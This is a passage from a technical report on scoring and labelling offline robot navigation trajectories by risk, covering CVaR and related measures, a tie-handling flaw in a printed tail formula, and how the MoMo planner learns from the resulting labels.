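*Spectral risk measures* soften this boundary. They are the weighted averages of CVaRs in the theorem above, and the weight they give a step never falls as its cost rises. Averaging the CVaR with the mean, for example, would give the two runs different scores. Averaging it with the maximum would give more weight to brief near misses. At α = 0.9, this second average raises C's score from 0.42 to 0.66 and leaves A at 0.4 and B at 0.8. Queeney and Benosman mention another spectral risk measure, the *Wang transform*, which uses the normal distribution to shift weight gradually towards higher costs.

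The *entropic value-at-risk* is coherent, unlike the entropic risk measure with the similar name. In this report's notation it is

EVaR = min over t > 0 of (1/t) × ln( E[exp(tδ)] / (1 − α) )

where E is the average over all steps. It is never lower than the CVaR at the same level, and the exponential makes it more sensitive to extreme costs. At α = 0.9 it also gives C a score of about 0.66, with A and B unchanged. Its drawback for labelling is that it is harder to explain. "The average of the worst tenth of the run" is a description that a user can check against a log.

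The maximum is the easiest measure to explain, and it has no level to choose. It is a reasonable label when the measurements are clean and a single close approach matters. Syed and colleagues use it in one experiment, where a robot arm carries a cube past a divider and the label is based on the greatest height the end of the arm reaches. They switched to the maximum to test whether the planner depends on a particular choice of label, and the plans still followed the user's setting.

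CVaR is a sensible compromise between the mean and the maximum. It is probably the best simple choice for noisy logs in which the amount of open floor varies, but a spectral measure could serve the same purpose with finer control over the weights.

### Do people judge risk this way?

If a label is meant to represent a person's tolerance for risk, it matters whether CVaR matches how people judge risk. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from human behaviour. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, with ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. The method used about a minute of driving per person to infer which coherent risk measure best explained that person's choices.

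The inferred styles ranged from risk-neutral to highly risk-averse. The model based on coherent risk measures predicted the driving better than one in which people minimise their average cost, especially where a crash was possible. This is evidence against the mean as a model of human judgement, but not evidence for CVaR in particular, because the model allowed any coherent measure.

*Cumulative prospect theory* is a rival account in which people treat gains and losses differently and exaggerate small probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) illustrates it with a choice between losing $500 for certain and a 10% chance of losing $5,000. People tend to take the gamble. The average loss is $500 either way, but at α = 0.9 the CVaR is $500 for the certain loss and $5,000 for the gamble. A weighted average of CVaRs is never below the mean loss, so it can't favour the gamble.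 Prospect theory's valuation usually violates translation invariance and subadditivity, so if people do judge risk this way, a coherent measure can't fully match their judgments.

In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people to imagine shopping for others during the COVID-19 pandemic and to choose between three paths through a grocery store. The shortest path took 5 minutes and carried the greatest risk of being coughed on, while the longest took 20 minutes and carried the least. Over nine such choices, prospect theory fitted the participants' answers better than CVaR or expected risk did.

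The design of the comparison favours prospect theory, however. Suresh and colleagues worked out which paths an expected-risk, a risk-averse and a risk-insensitive shopper would choose. For each participant, they measured CVaR's error as the distance to the nearer of the first two patterns and prospect theory's error as the distance to the nearest of all three, so prospect theory couldn't fit worse. The result does suggest that some people chose more boldly than CVaR allows for, although the sample was narrow, with participants aged 21 to 32 and 68 of them in engineering.

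The same study also found that people's questionnaire answers about their appetite for risk did not correlate with the paths they chose. This finding may matter more to anyone designing a safety dial, because a user who asks for a setting of 0.3 may not be happy with the plan that matches it.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares prospect theory with expected utility for robots that learn from human preferences about navigation. In preliminary experiments with preferences from risk-sensitive users, robots that assumed prospect theory learned what the users wanted much more accurately than robots that assumed expected utility. The comparison didn't include CVaR, so it doesn't show how CVaR would have done.

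All of these studies concern decisions in which a person weighs possible future outcomes. None asked people to judge a run that was already over, which is what labelling an old trajectory requires. A direct test would be to show people finished runs like A, B and C and ask which robot took the most risk. If most chose C, the maximum would be a better label than CVaR.

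## When does the score fail to separate risky from cautious trajectories?

The score becomes unreliable when a robot spends less than a tenth of its run near an obstacle. The steps near the obstacle then don't fill the worst 10%, and the zero-cost steps that make up the rest lower the average. In the bold run from the previous section, 30 of the 400 steps had a cost of 0.8, so the run scored 0.6 instead of 0.8.

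More open floor would lower the score further. If the same run had lasted 1,200 steps, its tail would have 120 steps and its score would be 0.2, the same as the cautious run's, even though the cautious run's robot stayed four times as far from the table.

### When CVaR ranks runs as the mean does

Suppose a run has T steps and at most (1 − α)T of them have a nonzero cost. The tail holds (1 − α)T steps, so all the costly steps fit into it and zero-cost steps fill any places left over. The costs in the tail therefore add up to the total cost of the run, and

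CVaR = total cost / ((1 − α)T) = mean / (1 − α).

If all of a run's cost falls within the worst 10% of its steps, its CVaR at α = 0.9 is ten times its mean. Extra steps across open floor then shrink both by the same factor, so avoiding dilution is no longer a reason to measure the tail instead of the mean.

If every trajectory in a dataset has a CVaR ten times its mean, labels made from CVaR are the same as labels made from the mean. Rescaling subtracts the lowest score in the dataset and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest. Both the difference and the gap are ten times larger with CVaR, so the factor cancels. If only some of the trajectories have this property, CVaR still ranks those trajectories among themselves as the mean does.

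Two runs can get the same label even when one robot comes much closer to an obstacle. If one 100-step run has 4 steps at a cost of 0.9 and another has 9 steps at 0.4, both have a total cost of 3.6 and a CVaR of 0.36. With an influence radius of 2 m, the first robot came within 0.2 m of an obstacle, while the second stayed 1.2 m away.

How often this happens depends on both the robot and the cost function. Syed and colleagues use six environments. In two of them, the cost is spread over most of the space, so zero-cost steps are probably rare. A third uses a maximum instead of CVaR. The other three have ordinary obstacles with an influence radius and are more prone to the problem. Runs in the simplest of these three average about 200 steps, so a close approach has to last about 20 steps to fill the tail.

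### Ties at zero

The formula in Syed and colleagues' paper is the tail conditional expectation (TCE). It averages every step at or above the threshold, which makes short approaches even harder to detect.

The printed formula differs only slightly from exact CVaR when no two costs are the same. In a 100-step run, the threshold is the 90th-lowest cost, and the formula averages that cost with the ten above it. If the eleven highest costs run from 0.80 down to 0.60 in equal steps, the formula gives 0.70 and exact CVaR gives 0.71.

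The difference is large when the threshold is zero. Costs are never negative, so every step meets the threshold and the printed formula returns the mean cost of the whole run. A 100-step run with nine steps at 0.5 and the rest at zero scores 0.045 by the printed formula and 0.45 by exact CVaR. With eleven steps at 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.5 and both methods give 0.5. Adding two costly steps therefore multiplies the printed formula's score by about eleven but raises exact CVaR by only a ninth.

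If the threshold is zero in every run, rescaling hides the error, and the labels again match those made from the mean. The error does harm when only some runs in a dataset have a zero threshold. With costs between 0 and 1, the printed formula can't give those runs a score above 0.1, however close the robot came to an obstacle.

The printed score can reverse the order of two very different runs. A run with nine steps at a cost of 0.9 scores 0.081, while a run with eleven steps at 0.1 scores 0.1. The robot that came within 0.2 m of an obstacle is therefore rated more cautious than the one that stayed 1.8 m away. Exact CVaR gives 0.81 for the first run and 0.1 for the second. If the printed scores in the dataset ranged from 0 to 0.8, the near miss would get a label of about 0.1, and the planner would learn from it as an example of caution.

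Ties at other values are less harmful, but they can also change how trajectories rank. In trajectory C they lower the score from 0.423 to 0.387, which puts C just below A instead of just above it. Such ties could arise if software reads the clearance from a coarse grid map, where many positions share the same distance.

This analysis uses the printed formula, but the labels may have been computed differently. Syed and colleagues write that the exact implementation details are in their code, which they planned to release after peer review. However, the obvious implementation, which computes the 90% quantile with a library function and averages the costs at or above it, has the same flaw.

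### Exactly ten costly steps

With exactly ten costly steps in a 100-step run, the printed score depends on the definition of a quantile. If 90 steps cost zero and ten cost 0.5, any threshold from 0 up to 0.5 separates the two groups, and different rules choose different values:

| Rule for the 90% quantile | Threshold | Printed formula | Exact CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest cost that at least 90% of steps don't exceed | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
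| Smallest cost that more than 90% of steps don't exceed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interpolation between the 90th and 91st costs, the default in the Python library NumPy | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), whom Syed and colleagues cite for CVaR, define the threshold by the rule in the first row. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) applies the same rule to samples, taking the 90th of 100 sorted values. Read literally, the printed formula therefore gives 0.05, but NumPy's default would give 0.5.

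Few runs will have a costly share of exactly 10%, though round numbers make this more likely. In *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori give an example where a bond has exactly a 5% chance of losing value and the tail is the worst 5% of outcomes. The average loss at or beyond the threshold is 20.9 if the threshold is the smaller of the two possible losses. It is 0 if the threshold is the outcome with no default, because the average then covers every outcome.

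Averaging only the steps strictly above the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of zero, a trajectory with nine or ten steps at a cost of 0.5 would score 0.5. But C would score 0.9, the cost of its single worst step, and A would have no score, because none of its steps has a cost above its threshold of 0.4.

### Why the tail needs a fixed size

The printed formula gives erratic results because the number of steps it averages changes with the data. Acerbi and Tasche show the consequences with a general version of the two-bond example from the previous section. Each loss has probability p and size N, and the tail share, 1 − α, lies between p and 2p.

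The chance of a loss on either bond alone, p, is smaller than the tail share, so the threshold is zero and the TCE is the average over all outcomes, pN. The chance of a loss on the pair, 2p, is larger than the tail share, so the threshold and the TCE are both N. The separate TCEs add up to 2pN, which is less than N, so the TCE isn't subadditive. With the earlier figures of p = 6% and N = 100, the TCE at α = 0.9 is 6 for each bond and 100 for the pair.

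CVaR divides by the tail share instead, which gives pN/(1 − α) for each loss. The tail share is less than 2p, so each CVaR is more than N/2, and their sum is always more than N, the value for the pair.

The same example shows that the TCE can jump when the level α changes. For one bond, the TCE is 6 at α = 0.93 and 100 at α = 0.95, while CVaR rises only from about 86 to 100. For the run with nine steps at 0.5, increasing α from 0.90 to 0.92 raises the printed score from 0.045 to 0.5.

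Acerbi and Tasche also prove that the TCE is never higher than CVaR, so the printed formula can only err by understating a run's score. The two are equal only if the steps at or above the threshold make up exactly the tail share or all have the same cost. This is why A and B get the right score from either formula.

Confusing the two measures is an old mistake. Acerbi and Tasche point out that a 2000 paper by Pflug stated that they were equal without conditions. Other work states the condition. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019), for example, considers only continuous costs, for which the average above the quantile equals the CVaR.

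### The correction

The correction keeps the size of the tail fixed. Acerbi and Tasche take it from the earlier paper by Acerbi and colleagues. For a log, it amounts to

CVaR = (S − (n − k)v) / k

where v is the threshold, n is the number of steps at or above it, S is the sum of their costs, and k = (1 − α)T is the intended size of the tail. The formula adds up all the qualifying steps, removes the surplus ones at the threshold cost and divides by k.

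In C, 31 steps with a total cost of 12 qualify, 21 too many. Removing 21 steps at 0.37 each leaves 4.23, and dividing by 10 gives 0.423. In the run with nine steps at 0.5, all 100 steps qualify, but the surplus 90 have zero cost, so the score is 4.5/10 = 0.45. The choice of quantile rule no longer affects the score. With ten steps at 0.5, thresholds of 0 and 0.5 both give 0.5.

The correction can also be written with fractional weights. Each of the thirty tied steps in C then counts as 0.3 of a step, so together with the worst step they make up exactly ten. Acerbi and colleagues use these weights to prove subadditivity. CVaR is the highest weighted average possible when each step's weight is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to k. The weights that give the highest average for the sum of two costs are also allowed for each cost separately, though other weights may give a higher average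 there. The separate CVaRs therefore add up to at least the CVaR of the sum.

Rockafellar and Uryasev reach the same number by taking a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of the costs strictly above it. For C, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.423. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) notes that this weighted average is coherent even though neither the VaR nor the mean above it is.

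Planning researchers already use corrections of this kind. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the simple definition of CVaR fails when the distribution jumps at the quantile, and counts the leftover probability separately. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), on risk-sensitive planning, gives the outcome at the edge of the tail only the fraction of its weight that fits inside the tail.

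### Length, speed and waiting

Exact CVaR still depends on how long the run lasts. Suppose the tail is the worst 10% of steps, and ten steps have a cost of 0.5 each. A 100-step run then scores 0.5, but a 200-step run scores 0.25 if the extra 100 steps are all on open floor with zero cost. Recording the same run twice as often doesn't change the score, because the number of costly steps and the length of the tail both double.

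Longer trajectories get lower scores, which is partly helpful because a cautious route between two points is usually longer than a direct one and should score lower. But Syed and colleagues generated several of their datasets with random starts and goals, so a run may be long only because the goal was far away. A bold robot on a long journey then gets a lower score than an equally bold one on a short journey.

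A robot that slows down to be careful near an obstacle also gets a riskier label than one that rushes past at the same distance. Suppose a robot takes 5 steps of a 100-step run to pass a table, each with a cost of 0.8. Its score is 0.4. If it slows to half speed beside the table, the pass takes 10 steps, the run takes 105 and the score rises to 8/10.5 = 0.76. At a third of the original speed, the pass fills the whole tail and the score reaches 0.8. The printed formula gives 0.04, 0.08 and 0.8 for the three runs.

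Staying longer beside something that might move, such as a dog, does add exposure, but staying longer beside a stationary table changes the score in the wrong direction.

Waiting can distort the score even more. Suppose a robot finishes the cautious 100-step run, which scored 0.2, and parks 0.8 m from a wall while the log continues for another 50 steps. Each of those steps has a cost of 0.6, and they more than fill the new 15-step tail, so the score triples to 0.6. Parking on open floor would add zero-cost steps, and enough of them would lower the score. Ending each log when the robot reaches its goal removes this error, although a goal close to a wall will still raise the score of every route that ends there.

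### Choosing a remedy

Four alternatives to the printed formula are exact CVaR, the average of a fixed number of worst steps, CVaR over only the steps inside the influence radius, and the maximum. The table gives their scores for some of the runs in this section, with α = 0.9 where a level is needed and the quantile rule of Rockafellar and Uryasev for the printed formula:

| Costly steps (all others are zero) | Printed formula | Exact CVaR | Worst 10 steps | Inside the radius only | Maximum |
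|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at 0.9, in 100 steps | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 9 at 0.4, in 100 steps | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 at 0.9, in 100 steps | 0.081 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 11 at 0.1, in 100 steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 at 0.5, in 100 steps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 at 0.5, in 200 steps | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
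| Trajectory C | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Exact CVaR should replace the printed formula because it removes the errors caused by ties and needs only a sort and a sum. The score would still depend on trajectory length, and it would still be equivalent to the mean when costly steps are rare.

Averaging a fixed number of worst steps stops extra time on open floor from changing the score. The bold and cautious runs from the previous section would score 0.8 and 0.2, however long the bold robot spent in the open. The number is best set as a duration, such as the worst two seconds, so that logs recorded at different rates are comparable. This score does not correspond to a single level α across runs, because two seconds is a larger share of a short run than of a long one. It also gives the same score to 4 steps at 0.9 and 9 steps at 0.4, and a slow pass still fills more of the tail than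 a fast one.

Scoring only the steps inside the influence radius separates those two runs, but it can reward a robot for getting closer to obstacles. Suppose a 300-step run has ten steps at a cost of 0.8 and no other costs, which gives a score of 0.8. If the robot had also skirted a wall for 190 of the other steps, at a cost of 0.1 each, there would be 200 steps inside the radius and 20 in the tail. The score would fall to (10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/20 = 0.45 even though no step became safer and 190 became riskier, which violates monotonicity.

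The maximum is unaffected by length, waiting on open floor or slow passes, but it is sensitive to sensor errors, as C shows.

Engineers can also keep exact CVaR and change its settings. Raising α to 0.95 halves the tail and restores the bold run's score to 0.8. Widening the influence radius gives more steps a nonzero cost, but it also changes every cost that was already nonzero. For slow passes, they could resample each log at equal distances instead of equal times, so that a robot following the same path gets the same score at any speed.

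Exact CVaR at a suitable level is probably enough when runs have similar lengths, but the average over a fixed duration is better when lengths differ widely. It helps to count the share of nonzero-cost steps in each run before choosing. If nearly every run is well above 10%, the printed formula and exact CVaR will give similar labels at α = 0.9. If many runs are below 10% and others are above it, the printed formula could label near misses as cautious.

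## How are offline trajectories labelled, and how does a planner use the labels?

A planner can learn to distinguish cautious from bold behaviour only if its data contain both. Datasets that densely cover a space at every level of caution are hard to find, so Syed and colleagues generated their own in simulation. They then scored each run, turned the score into a label and trained a planner on the labelled runs.

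### Generating cautious and bold runs

Two of the simulated robots, the Point (a dot) and the Ant (which has four legs), move across a floor plan. For these, Syed and colleagues adapted a method from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmark datasets for offline learning. Fu and colleagues pick random goals in a maze, plan a series of waypoints to each goal, and use a simple controller to steer from one waypoint to the next. Syed and colleagues changed the planning step to produce routes with different clearances.

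Their planning step divides the map into free and occupied cells and finds routes with *Q-iteration*. This algorithm repeatedly updates an estimate of the best total reward obtainable from each cell until the estimates settle. A move from cell s to one of its eight neighbours, s′, on the way to goal g earns the reward

R = −[1 + max(0, d_b(s′, g) − d_b(s, g)) + w × max(0, 1 − d_o(s)/θ)]

Every term in the brackets is a charge:

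- The 1 is a fixed charge per move, which favours short routes.
- The middle term adds a charge for moving away from the goal. Here d_b is the length of the shortest path between two cells.
- The last term is the linear proximity cost, with the distance to the nearest obstacle written d_o, multiplied by a weight w.

The weight w sets how far out of its way the robot will go to keep clear of an obstacle. Suppose the short route past the table takes 20 moves, five of which have a proximity cost of 0.8. Its total cost is 20 + 4w. A detour takes 26 moves and stays outside the influence radius, but three of its moves each lead one cell further from the goal, so its total cost is 29. The two totals are equal at w = 2.25, so Q-iteration picks the short route below that value and the detour above it.

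Each value of w defines one risk level. A controller with some randomness then moves the Point along the planned waypoints, and a pretrained policy moves the Ant along them, so runs at the same risk level still differ.

The other two robots need other methods. For the drone, Syed and colleagues trained policies to circle at different distances from the central column. For the robot arm, they enlarged the divider by different amounts before planning a path over or through it. The six datasets are:

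| Environment | Risk levels | Trajectories | Recorded steps | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, four obstacles | 3 | 16,557 | 3.31 million | 200 |
| Point, smoothly varying cost | 4 | 51,626 | 12.00 million | 232 |
| Point, apartment | 3 | 29,488 | 7.50 million | 254 |
| Ant, apartment | 3 | 20,186 | 7.50 million | 372 |
| Drone | 4 | 7,200 | 2.04 million | 283 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 63,000 | 1.73 million | 27 |

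The last column is the average number of steps per trajectory. At α = 0.9, the tail of an Ant run of average length has about 37 steps.

### From a score to a label

Syed and colleagues label each run without using the weight w. They treat the run as if it came from an unknown policy and compute its raw score from the path the robot actually took. They then rescale the scores so that the most cautious trajectory in the dataset gets 0 and the most risk-tolerant gets 1.

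The paper doesn't print a formula for the rescaling. The usual choice, which the previous section assumed, is min–max scaling:

Δ = (raw score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Three runs with raw scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would get labels of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the dataset also contained one run that scraped along a wall and scored 0.9, the labels would be 0, 0.125, 0.25 and 1. The three original runs would then fall in the bottom quarter of the scale, and if a user asked for 0.6, the planner would have been trained on no runs with labels between 0.25 and 1.

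The linear proximity cost can't exceed 1, which limits how much one extreme trajectory can compress the other labels. The drone's cost rises with distance from the column, so unless it has a cap, one flight far off course could compress the other labels much more.

Ranking the runs would remove the effect of outliers. The four runs would get labels of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, but the labels would no longer reflect how much the scores differ. A reasonable compromise is to set the ends of the scale at, for example, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the scores and label any score beyond those percentiles 0 or 1.

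The robot arm's label comes from its greatest height, not from CVaR. Greater height is safer, so the scale must be reversed, with the highest path at 0.

Every state in a trajectory receives the trajectory's label, so a doorway where many trajectories begin appears in the data with many different labels. This is useful because the planner has to learn that trajectories labelled 0.1 and 0.9 lead from the same doorway to different places.

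### Learning which states follow which

MoMo extends a planner from *Inference via Interpolation* (Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues, 2024) that uses no labels and was trained to recognise which states tend to follow which. A neural network called an encoder turns each state into a short list of numbers, called its *representation*. MoMo's representations have 4 numbers for the Point and 24 for the Ant. Training arranges the representations so that the distances between them reflect how likely one state is to lead to another.

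The training method is *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns by telling true pairs from false ones. A true pair is a state, called the anchor, and a later state from the same run. The number of steps between them is random, and each gap is γ times as likely as the gap one step shorter. Syed and colleagues use γ = 0.9 for most environments, which gives an average gap of about ten steps.

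The network receives a batch of 256 true pairs and has to match each anchor with its own future. It also has to do the reverse and match each future with its own anchor. It scores a possible match between a state s and a future x by

S = exp(−½ ‖Aψ(s) − ψ(x)‖²)

where ψ is the encoder and A is a matrix that predicts a future representation from the current one. The score is close to 1 when the prediction lands near x. Without A, the score would be the same in both directions, which is wrong for many pairs of states. As Eysenbach and colleagues point out, climbing a mountain is harder than sledding down it.

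The best possible score turns out to be a ratio of probabilities. Suppose the network sees an anchor s and a set of candidate futures. One is real, so it comes from the distribution p(x | s), and the rest come from the distribution of all states, p(x). The probability that candidate j is the real one is proportional to

p(xⱼ | s) × the product of p(xₖ) over all the other candidates.

Dividing each candidate's chance by the product of p(x) over all the candidates leaves p(xⱼ | s)/p(xⱼ) and doesn't change their relative chances. A network that matches pairs as well as possible must therefore give scores proportional to this ratio. The ratio is high when x follows s more often than x occurs overall, so a state doesn't score well just for being common.

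Matching futures to anchors lets the scale of the scores vary from anchor to anchor. Matching anchors to futures as well makes a single scaling constant apply to all pairs.

### Adding the label

In MoMo, each pair inherits the label of the run it came from, and the network scores all the candidate futures under the anchor's label. The argument above still holds if the anchor consists of a state and a label together. The learned score is then proportional to

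p(x | s, Δ) / p(x).

The denominator doesn't include Δ because the false candidates come from runs with any label.

Suppose that 2% of all recorded states are beside the corner of the table. For anchors at the doorway, 10% of the futures are beside the corner in runs labelled around 0.9 (bold), but only 0.5% are in runs labelled around 0.1 (cautious). Dividing each by the overall 2% gives a ratio of 5 for the bold label and 0.25 for the cautious one. Since the score depends on the squared distance between representations, the squared distance has to be 2 × ln(20), or about 6, larger under the cautious label. The same corner is therefore represented as farther from the doorway for a cautious user than for a bold one.

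The label changes these distances by altering both the encoder and the matrix A. To alter the encoder, Syed and colleagues use a technique from *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017). A small network takes Δ as input and outputs a scale λ and a shift β for each feature h inside the encoder. The encoder then replaces h with λh + β. A scale near zero suppresses a feature, and a negative scale reverses it.

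A simpler design would feed Δ into the encoder as one more input. Perez and colleagues note that this amounts to a shift without a scale. At the layer where Δ enters, a given Δ shifts every state's features by the same amount, so changing Δ can't change how much a feature matters. Later layers can still combine Δ with the state, but FiLM does this more directly.

Including Δ in the state creates a second problem, because the future states then have labels too. Both states in a true pair come from the same run and share its label, so the network could identify the true future by matching labels, without learning much about routes. MoMo prevents this because its candidate futures have no labels of their own.

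The matrix changes with the label as

A(Δ) = A₀ + U(Δ)V(Δ)ᵀ

where A₀ is common to all labels and the second part is a correction. U and V have two columns each, so the correction can respond to only two directions in the representation. Syed and colleagues chose this form because they expect most of what follows from a given state to be the same for all users. It also reduces the number of values that depend on Δ. For the Ant, the correction needs 96 values instead of 576. For the Point, whose matrix is only 4 by 4, it needs 16 either way, though the restriction to two directions still applies.

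The small networks that produce these scales, shifts and corrections take as inputs both Δ and sine and cosine waves of Δ. The waves are included because neural networks tend to learn slowly varying functions and could miss sharper changes as Δ varies. Δ itself is still needed because the waves have the same values at Δ = 0 and Δ = 1.

Conditioning makes training require more computation. The network has to encode each of the 256 futures in a batch under the label of each anchor, for a total of 65,536 combinations. Syed and colleagues still trained a model in about two hours on one consumer graphics card.

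### From a query to a plan

The planner encodes the user's start and goal under the chosen Δ, giving representations z₀ and z_g, and calculates the waypoints between them.

The calculation relies on a result by Eysenbach and colleagues. If the representations follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and if the scores really are proportional to the probability ratio, then the representation of a future state is also normally distributed around a shrunken version of Az. The most likely position of a single waypoint is then

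z = (c/(c+1) × AᵀA + (c+1)/c × I)⁻¹ (Az₀ + Aᵀz_g)

where I is the identity matrix and c limits the average size of the representations. The last bracket adds a forward prediction from the start to a backward prediction from the goal. If A is the identity and c = 10, the value in MoMo, the waypoint is (z₀ + z_g)/2.009, almost exactly halfway.

When there are several waypoints, each depends directly only on its two neighbours. The planner finds them all at once by solving a system of linear equations, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of waypoints. The tests with the Point and the Ant use 12 waypoints, so the system has 48 unknowns for the Point and 288 for the Ant.

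A straight line between two representations can correspond to a curved route across the room. The representations between the doorway and the goal should belong to states on the detour under a cautious label, and to states beside the table under a bold one.

Finally, the planner turns the waypoints back into positions. It encodes recorded states that it kept aside, using the same Δ, and picks the state whose encoding is closest to each waypoint. These states can come from runs with any label, because only their representation under the current Δ matters.

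This procedure does not add up the cost of the finished plan or check it against a limit. Syed and colleagues warn that where recorded states are sparse, the closest match to a safe waypoint could be an unsafe state. They also acknowledge that conditioning on Δ spreads the data more thinly and makes both assumptions behind the calculation harder to satisfy. How much such errors affect the plans is an open question.

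### When extra risk buys nothing

The labels indicate preference well only if, as Syed and colleagues assume, extra risk in the data always came with a gain in efficiency.

The planned routes for the Point and the Ant meet a version of this assumption by design. At any positive w, Q-iteration would not choose a route if another route to the same goal had a lower total proximity cost and no greater penalty for its moves, because the other route would have a higher reward. This guarantee covers the total cost along the planned route, whereas the label uses the tail of the costs along the route the robot actually took. Still, serious violations are unlikely in data made this way.

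Logs from human drivers or faulty robots come with no such guarantee. Consider three runs between the same two points, with an influence radius of 2 m:

| Run | Steps | Closest stretch | Raw score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful detour | 120 | 12 steps at 1.6 m | 0.2 | 0 |
| Direct route | 80 | 8 steps at 0.4 m | 0.8 | 1 |
| Clumsy run | 150 | 30 steps at 0.4 m from a wall | 0.8 | 1 |

The driver of the clumsy run may have wanted to leave a wide margin but steered badly. The run still gets the same label as the direct route, so the planner learns from both what a user wants at Δ = 1. If training samples anchors uniformly from all recorded states, slow runs carry more weight because they contain more states. The clumsy run supplies 150 of the 230 states with this label (65%), so a user in a hurry could well get a plan that follows the wall.

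This is a familiar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's goals and how well the person pursues them. A driver who wants to hit walls and steers perfectly behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid them and always makes the worst choice. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one either, because some absurd explanations are at least as simple as the sensible one. The paper concludes that the inference needs an assumption from outside the data.

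MoMo assumes efficient behaviour, which rules out clumsiness as an explanation for closeness and leaves only tolerance for risk. Applying this assumption where it is false is dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) raises the same concern about methods that assume nearly optimal behaviour, since a wrong model of how people act could lead to systematic errors about what they want.

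An alternative is to estimate skill as well as preference. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) defines expertise as the ability to choose actions that fit one's own objective. Its model has a set of parameters for the objective and a separate parameter for how random the person's choices are. An expert nearly always picks the best action for the objective, while a novice's actions depend less on the objective. In simulation, estimating both together gave errors about a hundred times smaller, on average, than starting from wrong assumptions about the person.

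A very clumsy driver's log contains little information about preference, however good the method. Comparing drivers also works less well when all of them are poor. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a model that estimates each demonstrator's expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. Its errors were below 0.004 when expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, but rose to around 0.1 on most tasks when expertise ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, which made them as large as the range itself.

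A safeguard that takes less work is to look for runs that are both slower and less safe than another run with a similar start and goal. The clumsy run took longer than the careful detour and had a higher score, so a trade-off between speed and safety can't explain it. An engineer could remove such runs before training if the dataset has enough comparable runs.

### When the surroundings force closeness

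Even a perfect driver can get a misleading label. Suppose the dataset also includes runs through a corridor 1.2 m wide. A robot in the exact middle is 0.6 m from both walls, so each step costs 0.7. If the close stretch fills the tail in every run, the labels are:

| Run | Distance in the tail | Raw score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, wide berth | 1.6 m | 0.20 | 0 |
| Open room, close pass | 0.4 m | 0.80 | 0.92 |
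| Corridor, down the middle | 0.6 m | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Corridor, along one wall | 0.3 m | 0.85 | 1 |

The robot in the middle of the corridor was as cautious as it could be, but its label is closer to that of the bold robot in the room. The score correctly reflects the robot's greater exposure to risk, because the corridor leaves less room for error, but it misrepresents how much risk the robot preferred to take.

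Because of this confusion, a user who wants a careful crossing of the corridor has to set the dial to about 0.77. If the same journey also crosses the room, that setting could bring the robot needlessly close to the table. At Δ = 0, the planner has no examples of a robot crossing the corridor. The linear equations still have a solution, so the user gets a plan without any warning that the data don't support it.

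The datasets that Syed and colleagues made with random starts and goals probably contain milder versions of this problem. A run planned at the boldest risk level gets a label near 0 if there was nothing to pass on the way, and one planned at the most cautious level gets a higher label if its goal lies in a tight corner. They know the risk level behind each run, so they could check how closely the labels follow it, but they don't report doing so.

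One remedy is to rescale the scores separately for each start and goal. The wide berth and the middle of the corridor would then both get 0, and the close pass and the run along the wall would both get 1. This requires several runs for each pair of endpoints, which are easy to generate in simulation but harder to find in old logs. It also changes the meaning of the user's setting, since 0 would mean "as cautious as this journey allows", which in the corridor is still only 0.6 m from the walls.

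### What a setting of 0.5 means

A label of 0.5 has no fixed meaning in metres. With min–max scaling, it is the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores in one dataset. If the scores run from 0.1 to 0.3, the midpoint is 0.2. With an influence radius of 2 m, that is an average clearance of 1.6 m over the worst tenth of the run. If the scores run from 0.3 to 0.9, the midpoint is 0.6 and the clearance is 0.8 m. (Both conversions assume that the robot was inside the influence radius for the whole tail.)

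The midpoint also doesn't represent the typical run. In the earlier example with an outlier, three of the four runs had labels of 0.25 or less. A label of 0 goes to the most cautious run available, which might still have passed very close to obstacles, so it doesn't mean the run was safe.

Adding new data can change all the old labels. If engineers add a batch of riskier runs, every earlier run moves down the scale, and a planner retrained on the new labels will respond differently to the same setting. A user who was happy with a setting of 0.5 may find the robot passing closer than before.

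With a fixed limit, a trajectory's label doesn't depend on the other runs in the dataset. Haroon and Fleming, for example, count a trajectory as unsafe if its total cost exceeds a set budget. The drawback is that a yes-or-no label doesn't let a planner choose among many levels of safety.

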